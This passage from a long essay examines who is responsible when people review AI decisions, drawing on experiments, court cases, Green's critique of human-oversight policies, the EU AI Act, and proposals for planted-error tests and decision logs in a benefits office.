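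In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) instead attribute responsibility by considering what would have happened if the person had decided without AI. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each part of a process affects the others, which lets a researcher change one part and work out the result. In their main case, an AI system decides when it is confident and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. They divide the errors into three groups and test the method on chest X-rays.

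| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would have made it alone, and the system passed her the case | The doctor | 2 |
| The doctor would have made it alone, but the system decided | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases | 83 |
| The doctor would have been right alone, but the system decided | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases | 73 |

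The method attributes only two of the 158 errors to the doctor. But a stronger image-recognition model stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about medicine. Naming the AI as a responsible party also conflicts with the view that software can cause harm but cannot deserve blame.

Comparing a person's decision with the one she would have made alone works in Maya's case. She stopped a payment because the system had merged two men's records. Without the system, she would have seen the right file and continued the payment, so the error isn't hers. But Ruth would probably have read the doctor's letter without a mark to rely on, so the same test would excuse her too. The method has no category for someone who could have decided correctly but let the AI do her thinking. It also makes a doctor who receives an impossible case responsible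 for an error she could not have avoided.

### How responsible people feel

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw rectangles and decided whether each was intact or defective. Defective ones tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the rectangle.

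For half of the students, the rectangles' lengths overlapped so much that a person working alone could sort about 69 percent of them correctly. For the other half, a person working alone could sort about 87 percent correctly. Every student sorted 100 rectangles with a system that was right 69 percent of the time and another 100 with a system that was right 87 percent of the time. Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility an ideal inspector would have had and the share the students actually had. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it, and turned the answers into a rating of felt responsibility from 1 to 7.

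| Student's ability alone | System's accuracy | Ideal share | Actual share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' sense of responsibility closely followed how much they had actually contributed. But their opinion of the system influenced it more than their contribution did. That could be a problem in an office where the manager praises the software every week, because officers might feel less responsible than they are.

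The second row shows the objection to the model in real data. Weaker inspectors with a good system should have contributed only 12 percent but contributed 46 percent, because they relied too much on their own judgment. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light, so their additional "responsibility" consisted largely of bad decisions.

A person's share of responsibility depends on the system's settings as well as its ability. Douer and Meyer describe a version of the better system that almost never misses a defective item but shows a red light for about 65 percent of intact ones. According to the model, a weaker inspector's ideal share would then rise from 12 to 73 percent, because a red light would be only weak evidence of a defect. Similarly, an agency that sets its software to catch every ineligible claim leaves more of the judgment to its officers.

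Nothing bad happened to anybody in the factory experiment. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a task with a more serious outcome, supervising a simulated delivery drone. The 274 participants each watched ten short flights in which the drone got into trouble, and had seven seconds to choose how to respond. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system could make some unavailable. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

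Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference. Faas and colleagues report a test statistic (H = 98.87) but no standardised effect size. The statistic converts to an eta squared of about 0.36, a large effect, so the number of actions accounted for roughly 36 percent of the variation in people's ranked answers.

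Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. Faas and colleagues measured something close to it with statements such as "I could have prevented the drone from crashging". People with one action agreed with these less, with an effect of about 0.21 on the same scale. They also felt they had understood and foreseen the crash less well (about 0.06). According to the paper's summary, judgements of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but the detailed results show a small difference of about 0.03 between the groups. Judgements of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly.

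No participant in any group could have prevented the last crash. If participants had that crash in mind, those with two or more actions felt responsible because of a choice they only seemed to have. But participants with more actions had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, so some may have been thinking of drones they could have saved.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers could use meaningless choices to make supervisors look responsible. Joan's two buttons are close to such a choice, and the experiment gives some reason to think she would feel responsible anyway. Not every extra option has this effect. Participants with one available action could also reject it, but doing nothing wouldn't rescue the drone. They rarely rejected the action, and being able to do so evidently didn't make them feel as responsible as the other groups.

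### How observers assign blame

People who judge someone else's decision often know little about how much choice the decision-maker had. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments with 200 people each, using 100 real bail cases from Broward County, Florida. The first compared AI and human advisers, and the second compared AI and human decision-makers. Participants rated each agent on eight kinds of responsibility.

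Study participants gave humans more responsibility than AI for duties and powers, such as the task of protecting a defendant's rights or the authority to prevent further crimes. They treated humans and AI alike in assigning blame and in judging who caused the outcome and who owed victims compensation. They also expected both to justify themselves. People can therefore see a task as a human's responsibility and still blame the AI when it goes badly.

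The answers about compensation are hard to interpret because software has no money to pay anyone. Some participants may have wanted the victim to receive compensation without thinking about who would pay. The experiments also compare one kind of agent with another, so they don't show how much blame a judge avoids by following an AI's advice.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each read about an AI system that recommended either standard or non-standard care to a doctor, who either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient always came to harm, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

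Legal scholars had warned that doctors would increase their liability if they followed AI advice to depart from standard care, but the participants' answers were less simple. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care less liable than doctors who rejected one. But doctors who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Doctors were safest when they gave standard care that the AI had also recommended, which they cannot do when the AI recommends something else.

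Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a newer experiment on whether the way a doctor uses AI affects perceived liability. Researchers asked 282 mock jurors to consider a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he looked at it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the one who looked twice.

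Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so the jurors were partly judging the process. The radiologist who first read the scan without AI had his own view to compare with the AI's. But he also read the scan twice instead of once, and jurors may have rewarded the extra effort. A version of the study in which he read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag would help separate these explanations. Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors found against him.

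In an earlier experiment by the same team, using the same case, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the bleed too. This supports the idea that agreeing with an AI protects a doctor from liability. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, fears that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI for this reason, and that patients will face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result.

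The jurors may have been fair. If software could see the bleed, a careful radiologist probably could have too, so the flag is some evidence of carelessness. This evidence is weaker the more often the AI flags healthy scans. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when the researchers told them the AI's error rates, as they should if the AI often raises false alarms. A hospital that keeps no record of its system's error rate therefore leaves its doctors without a useful defence.

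### From mock jurors to real juries

All these experiments use vignettes, short written cases that people judge alone. Participants know that the radiologist looked at the scan twice, but in a trial that could be the main point in dispute, and the patient's lawyer could ask whether the second look lasted more than a few seconds.

Jurors also hear medical experts, usually on both sides. Kevin Tobia, whose study left out expert testimony, said in a statement quoted by DOTmed that the result of a real case depends on that testimony as well as the jury's decision. A persuasive expert could explain that the bleed was almost invisible, or that the AI flags half of all scans. Some countries don't use juries for these cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, consider legal systems in which court-appointed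 experts determine liability, so the general public's opinions matter much less.

The share of juries that would find a doctor liable can differ from the share of individuals who would. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random and each jury adopts the view most of its members held at the start. If 75 percent of people are against the radiologist, about 95 percent of juries would start with a majority against him. If 53 percent of people are against him, about 47 percent of juries would. The 22-point gap between individuals would become a 48-point gap between juries. Real juries don't follow this rule exactly, and discussion could just as well reduce the gap, but an experiment on people who never talk to each other can't show which happens.

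Public opinion may also change. Participants in the 2021 study judged medical AI more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who rely on AI every day might think worse of a doctor who ignored it, or they might be more forgiving because they have seen it make mistakes.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so vignettes can't show how most of them end, but they may still influence the outcome. Lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do, and Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiment, expects hospitals to use such findings when deciding whether to settle. The judgments of 282 participants about a hypothetical radiologist could then affect whether a real one keeps his good reputation.

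## When a reviewer has enough control to be held to account

Joan can press either button, so she could always have decided differently, but she hardly controls what happens to a claimant. A reviewer has meaningful control over a decision when she has the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different one, and when her employer does not penalise her for disagreeing with the system.

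Researchers who study how people supervise AI use similar lists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a reviewer can get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and whether stepping in is practical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four requirements proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control of one's own faculties (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

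Both lists include motivation, which makes sense when designing an office where staff are supposed to catch errors. But it would be a mistake to require motivation before holding anyone to account. Ruth had the file, the time and the power to leave the payment alone, and she deserves blame because she didn't bother to look.

### The officer's eight minutes

The benefits officer has authority over a marked claim if she can leave it in payment without anyone else's approval. If her manager has to approve each of these decisions, they share control, and if he always refuses, she has none.

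A reviewer has enough information if she can open the medical letters and earnings records and knows roughly how often the system is wrong and on what kinds of claim. Maya had all of this and was still blameless, so control alone isn't enough for blame.

Time is harder to judge, because eight minutes is only an average. Suppose 50 of the day's 60 claims take five minutes each to check properly, and the other ten, with long psychiatric histories, take 40 minutes each. Checking them all would take 650 minutes, and she has 480. She could check every simple claim and five of the long ones in 450 minutes, but she would not have time for the other five that day.

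Her control over those five depends on whether the agency lets her leave them for tomorrow. If it does, the claimants keep their payments and she has enough time for every decision she makes. If the agency insists on 60 decisions by the end of the day, she has to guess, and it would be unfair to blame her for guessing wrong.

Some reviewers with little time choose sensibly what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer that the AI seemed to grade badly. It would be fair to ask an officer who did the same why she chose those claims, but she can choose well only if someone has told her where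 the system tends to fail.

Competence means being able to read a psychiatric report and apply the benefit rules to it. An officer may have this skill when the agency installs the system and lose it after two years of reading its marks instead of the reports.

Penalties for disagreeing can be informal. The manager might rank officers by how many marked claims they stop, or ask for an explanation whenever an officer leaves a payment in place. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A small penalty doesn't excuse an officer who takes money from someone she knows is entitled to it, though the threat of losing her job goes further towards excusing her.

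All these conditions come in degrees and vary from claim to claim, so an inquiry has to establish how far they were met for the particular claim. A general assurance that "a human reviews every case" doesn't show this.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that taking part in a process isn't enough to give a person control, as when someone is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

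The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this account of moral responsibility to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and derive two conditions that the arrangement has to meet.

They call one condition tracking. It requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that different facts would have led to a different result. Their example of a failure is a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A marking system might similarly learn that letters from a certain clinic often go with ineligible claims, and mark an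 entitled claimant because he is a patient there.

The benefits office meets this condition if the payment would have continued had the claimant been entitled to it. The officer counts as part of the arrangement, so an office with a mediocre system can meet the condition if she reliably catches the system's mistakes. Ruth's office does not meet it, because she would have stopped the payment whatever the file contained.

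The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. The same could happen if the benefits software's engineers knew that it misread one hospital's reports, but the agency's manager, who had promised to answer for any errors, did not.

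These conditions describe control over a system, which is different from control by a particular employee. One well-informed manager is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, even if Joan sees only a name and a mark. Control also doesn't guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it, which makes her easier to blame. The same would be true of an agency director who deliberately set the system to cut valid claims.

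They also argue that users have a duty to find out whether a system lets them do their job. A pilot should check his aircraft's collision-avoidance system before take-off, or have someone check it for him, because he may have no way to correct a fault in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Joan neglected her duty if she never told anyone that she couldn't open the files.

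### Whether people can do the checking

An officer with plenty of time and a complete file may still be bad at spotting errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

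Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having someone approve each output without reading it. Another fourteen stress that staff may override the algorithm. But people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. Green cites research on police in London who believed that a face-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word. They suggest giving reviewers explanations, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

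Green thinks checking an algorithm's predictions is inherently difficult. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's example of a court taking false comfort from human oversight is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any. The court was worried about the quality of the tool,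 which a judge's discretion does not improve.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions about what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. The benefits officer often has an easier task, because a doctor's letter in the file can show that the system is wrong. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His argument is a good reason to test reviewers before relying on them, but we can't tell from it how a given test will turn out.

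### Judges who override an algorithm

The most detailed evidence about overrides comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city made decisions more accurate by overriding an algorithm's recommendations, which they often did.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, for instance, they are compared with the 80 that the algorithm considers safest. A simple count of missed court dates and new arrests would favor strict judges, because they release fewer people. With the release rates matched, a judge's strictness or leniency doesn't affect the result, and she does worse than the algorithm only if she picks the wrong people to release.

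The comparison requires an estimate, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the results from judges with different release rates to estimate the missing outcomes, and got similar answers with several estimation methods and definitions of misconduct.

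Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent chose no better than a coin toss would have.

The best judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and years of experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The best judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious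 violent crime while on release.

### Blaming someone who defers

If nine in ten judges make matters worse by overriding the algorithm, it seems odd to blame a judge for following it. If she has never seen figures on her own overrides, her best guess is that she is in that majority. She would then be right to defer if she wanted only to predict misconduct accurately.

This excuse applies only to a judge who listened to the case and concluded that the algorithm was probably a better guide than her own impression. It doesn't apply to Ruth, who never opened the file and so had no impression to set aside. The excuse also weakens once a judge has seen her record. If she knows she is among the 10 percent, deferring in a doubtful case wastes a skill that the public pays her to use.

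An agency also contradicts itself if it advertises an officer's review when it buys the system, then excuses the officer's deference as reasonable when a claimant complains. If its officers can usually catch the system's mistakes, the agency can fairly blame an officer who doesn't try. If they can't, it shouldn't tell claimants that the review protects them, and it should answer for the errors itself.

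The findings also suggest being slow to blame people for honest overrides that prove wrong. Most of the weaker judges probably believed they were helping. Their court could have measured their results and told them they weren't, but it could not have identified the good judges by age or experience.

### Making the agency prove that review works

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that using the system crosses no "red line", such as violating basic rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far independent tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

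| Need for individual judgement | Trustworthy algorithm | Untrustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mostly or entirely algorithm | Mostly or entirely people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |
| High | Mostly or entirely people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | People only |

Under this scheme, the benefits agency might let a well-tested system handle duplicate claims on its own but keep it away from psychiatric histories until experiments showed that officers decide better with it. The experiments would start with ordinary volunteers, move on to real officers, and continue as monitoring after the launch. The agency would publish its case, which would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use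 surveillance technology.

The proposal's strength is that it puts the burden on the people who choose the system, but it does less for an individual claimant. Even if a council approves a marking system after an excellent debate, a man whose payment stopped by mistake will still need somebody to look at his file and explain what happened.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's criticism but think organisations can design oversight that works. Their framework, from a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over thousands of scans, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. A reviewer who notices a pattern she can't fix passes it to someone who can. Passing it on could have exposed the fault that merged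 the records in Maya's case.

They also offer a template in which an organisation writes down who checks what, with which powers and under which constraints. When they applied it to a hiring process, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the checking to the other. They tested whether the template was practical and useful in four fields, but not whether oversight caught more errors afterwards. An organisation can therefore use the framework to learn what to look for, but the framework doesn't yet have the evidence Green demands.

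In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are more hostile to the usual phrase, "human in the loop", and compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. A loop makes sense in robotics, where a person reads a sensor and sends back an instruction. In a benefits office, information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, and the phrase hides what the officer can see, when she can step in, and whether doing so makes any difference. *Humanwashing* also notes that laws which apply only to fully automated decisions give companies a reason to say a human is involved without giving details.

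Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also led to losses when the AI was better than the person, and to gains when the person was better. These results suggest that adding a reviewer to an already superior system is unlikely to make it more accurate. But an officer working with the AI may still do better than the officer would alone, and a claimant may reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a person who can explain the decision.

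### Telling a real review from a nominal one

According to Green, European and British data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This test works badly when the system is good, because even careful reviewers will then agree with it often.

Suppose the system is right in 98 percent of cases. A perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 percent of the time, and one who never looks agrees 100 percent of the time. On a day with 60 claims, the system has about a 30 percent chance of making no mistakes, and then the two reviewers produce identical records. The difference would show over several months, but a lazy reviewer who knew that agreement rates were being checked could overrule the system on one claim in 50 at random and match the perfect reviewer's rate.

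An agency can tell them apart by planting claims with known errors among the real ones, the method Yin and colleagues proposed for giving people a reason to check. The table shows the average results expected from four hypothetical reviewers over 1,000 ordinary claims and 50 planted errors.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the system on 1,000 ordinary claims | Catches of 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
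| Perfect | 980 | 50 |
| Catches half the errors | 990 | 25 |
| Never looks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Never looks, rejects 2% at random | 980 | 1 |

Chance matters much less with 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will nearly always find between 18 and 32 of the 50, far from both zero and a perfect score. If planted errors made up 5 percent of the officer's queue, she would see three a day, and the test would take about 17 working days.

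The agency also has to include claims that the system marked correctly, because an officer who rejected every mark would catch all 50 errors. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, and the theory behind that phrase supplies a score that takes account of both kinds of mistake:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of planted errors the officer catches, F is the share of correct marks she wrongly rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. An officer who catches 40 of 50 errors and wrongly rejects 5 of 50 correct marks scores about 2.1. One who catches 45 but wrongly rejects 25 scores about 1.3, so she is worse at telling good marks from bad even though she catches more errors. An officer who decides by coin toss scores 0, though she got the highest possible score on the entropy measure of responsibility.

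A planted claim tests the tracking condition, which is whether the outcome would have been different if the facts had been. A low score doesn't show whose fault it is, though. Joan would fail as badly as Ruth, because the evidence that exposes the error isn't on her screen. The agency can find the cause by changing one condition at a time. If an officer catches 15 errors with eight minutes per claim and 45 with an hour, the quota is the cause. If Joan's score jumps when she gets access to the files, whoever designed her screen is at fault. If an officer has the file and an hour and still catches 15, she may need training or a different job. And if she does well only when she knows she's being tested, she has enough control to be held to account.

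The agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so officers who pass may still miss a fault that nobody anticipated.

### Cigna's claim reviews

Some reviews are so fast that no test is needed. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the benefits officer would finish her day's 60 claims in 72 seconds.

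The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is far simpler than a modern AI system, since it compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers that treatment. Cigna has said that PxDx checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures after treatment and helps doctors get paid faster.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They allege that it used its PxDx algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, a federal judge found that the six named plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to show that Cigna wrongly denied them benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let them amend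 those claims and allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Patients can't easily tell what process produced a refusal, and InsuranceNewsNet reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

The two sides in the case are still exchanging evidence. *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026), an August court filing, records that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses will testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

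If the reported figure is right, nobody could have read the patients' files in that time, so the doctors reviewed them in name only. That alone doesn't show that the doctors deserve most of the blame. A doctor who could have opened each file but chose to sign in bulk is in Ruth's position, while one whose employer gave her thousands of refusals to sign and no time to read them is closer to Joan's.

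### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several of the conditions of control legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and many used in hiring and in courts.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Joan's screen probably wouldn't meet this standard. She can reverse a mark by pressing the other button, but nothing on the screen helps her interpret it.

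Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support. It does not mention time or protection from penalties for disagreeing, so a claimant's lawyer would have to argue that an officer with 60 claims a day, or one whose manager marks her down for every override, lacks the "necessary support".

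Neither article requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. An agency could train its officers and give them full authority, then find in a test with 50 planted claims that they miss most mistakes. Green criticised the Commission's original proposal on this point because it called for testing the algorithm before use, but not for testing people and the algorithm together.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as benefits and hiring, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits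 agency in the EU can limit an officer like Joan to her two buttons without breaching Article 26(2), although data protection law still restricts decisions where the human's role is only a formality.

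## What a decision log must record

An agency can learn how well an officer usually checks by planting errors in her queue. But a claimant who appeals wants to know what she did with his claim, and her signature on the letter doesn't show that. To find out, he needs a decision log that she filled in at the time.

People easily confuse a decision log with a system log or a model explanation. A system log records what happened in the software. In the benefits office, it might show that the system marked a claim at 23:10, that an officer opened it at 9:59 the next morning, and that she pressed the "stop" button at 10:07. A model explanation covers why the system produced its output, for example because the claimant's earnings looked too high. Neither record shows whether the officer spent those eight minutes reading the medical evidence, or whether she found the system's reason convincing.

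### A specimen entry

Maya stopped a payment because the system had merged the files of two men with the same name and date of birth. Her entry in a good log might look like this.

| Field | Maya's entry | What a tribunal can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the system | Is this claimant probably ineligible? Mark any score above 0.7 (the claims manager set this threshold on 1 June) | Who decided how suspicious a claim must look |
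| Output and version | Marked, score 0.81, "earnings above limit". Version 4.2, 13 September, 23:10 | Whether she followed the system, and which other claims the same version handled |
| Her view before seeing the mark | Probably ineligible because of earnings (10:04) | Whether the mark changed her mind |
| What she checked | Claim form, doctor's letter of 12 May, earnings record E-311. Officers may not contact employers | What evidence she used and what was out of her reach |
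| Decision | Stop payment from 1 October | The same as from the letter |
| Reason for agreeing or overriding | Agrees. E-311 shows full-time work since March. Name and date of birth match | Which fact the claimant has to dispute |
| Name, time and powers | Maya, benefits officer, 14 September. Opened 9:59, decided 10:07. Could have continued the payment without approval | Whether she had the time and authority to decide otherwise |

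Suppose the claimant appeals and says he has no job. The tribunal asks for record E-311 and discovers that it belongs to another man. The entry shows that Maya read the record and had a sensible reason to believe it, so the tribunal can turn to whoever was responsible for merging the files. The agency can also look for other claims in which version 4.2 made the same mistake. From the letter alone, the tribunal would know only that Maya, like Ruth, had stopped a payment to someone entitled to it.

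Ruth could type "read doctor's letter" without opening it, but the system log can show whether the document was ever on her screen. She could still open the letter without reading it, but her entry would then be a false statement about her own conduct, which is harder to excuse than relying on a mark.

The hardest field to fill in is the officer's view before she sees the mark. Officers normally receive only marked claims, so they know the system's answer before they start. The agency would have to mix in unmarked claims and hide the mark until the officer had typed her view. If a quarter of her 60 daily claims were unmarked, she would review only 45 marked ones, and she could still guess that most were marked. An agency might reasonably do this one day a month and leave the field blank on other days.

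Keeping the log also takes time. The software might fill in everything except the officer's first view, the evidence she checked and her reason. If those take her 40 seconds per claim, she will spend 40 minutes on them in a day of 60 claims, enough time to handle five more.

Once Maya has decided, she should be able to add a dated correction but not change the entry. A reason she writes after the claimant appeals is weak evidence of why she decided as she did. Even a timestamp of 10:07 can't rule out that she found the reason after making up her mind. But if she recorded "entitled" as her first view and decided three minutes later to stop the payment, a reviewer would know to start by asking why she changed her mind.

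Her manager could also use these entries to monitor her. He could rank officers by minutes per claim, or count how often their first views differed from the mark and treat those who often disagreed with it as troublemakers. Officers who expected this would type "unsure" every time, and the field would become useless. The agency could show individual entries only to people handling an appeal or a random check, and give managers only office-wide averages, which would be enough to tell whether a quota was too high.

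Agency staff will probably never read most log entries. The claimant has the strongest incentive to read his, so the agency could copy Maya's reason into its letter to him. If he saw "full-time work since March", he could reply that he has no job, and the agency might discover the error within a week. The letter would also tell him something about another man's employment, but very little.

### The cancelled humanities grants

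A lawsuit over research grants accidentally produced something close to a decision log. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received notices ending their grants, which were worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and several grantees.

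On 7 May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled for the plaintiffs. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that the officials who chose which grants to cancel had no legal power to do so.

Those officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience of government or of managing grants. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated grants for any connection with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh started from these ratings. Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality",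 and listed some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, in under 120 characters. The resulting spreadsheet has more than 1,100 rows. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

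ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibition, and for a project to digitise recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project involving veterans in West Texas. Neither answer would have proved much alone, but the spreadsheet contained both, so McMahon could compare them. She concluded that the difference was race.

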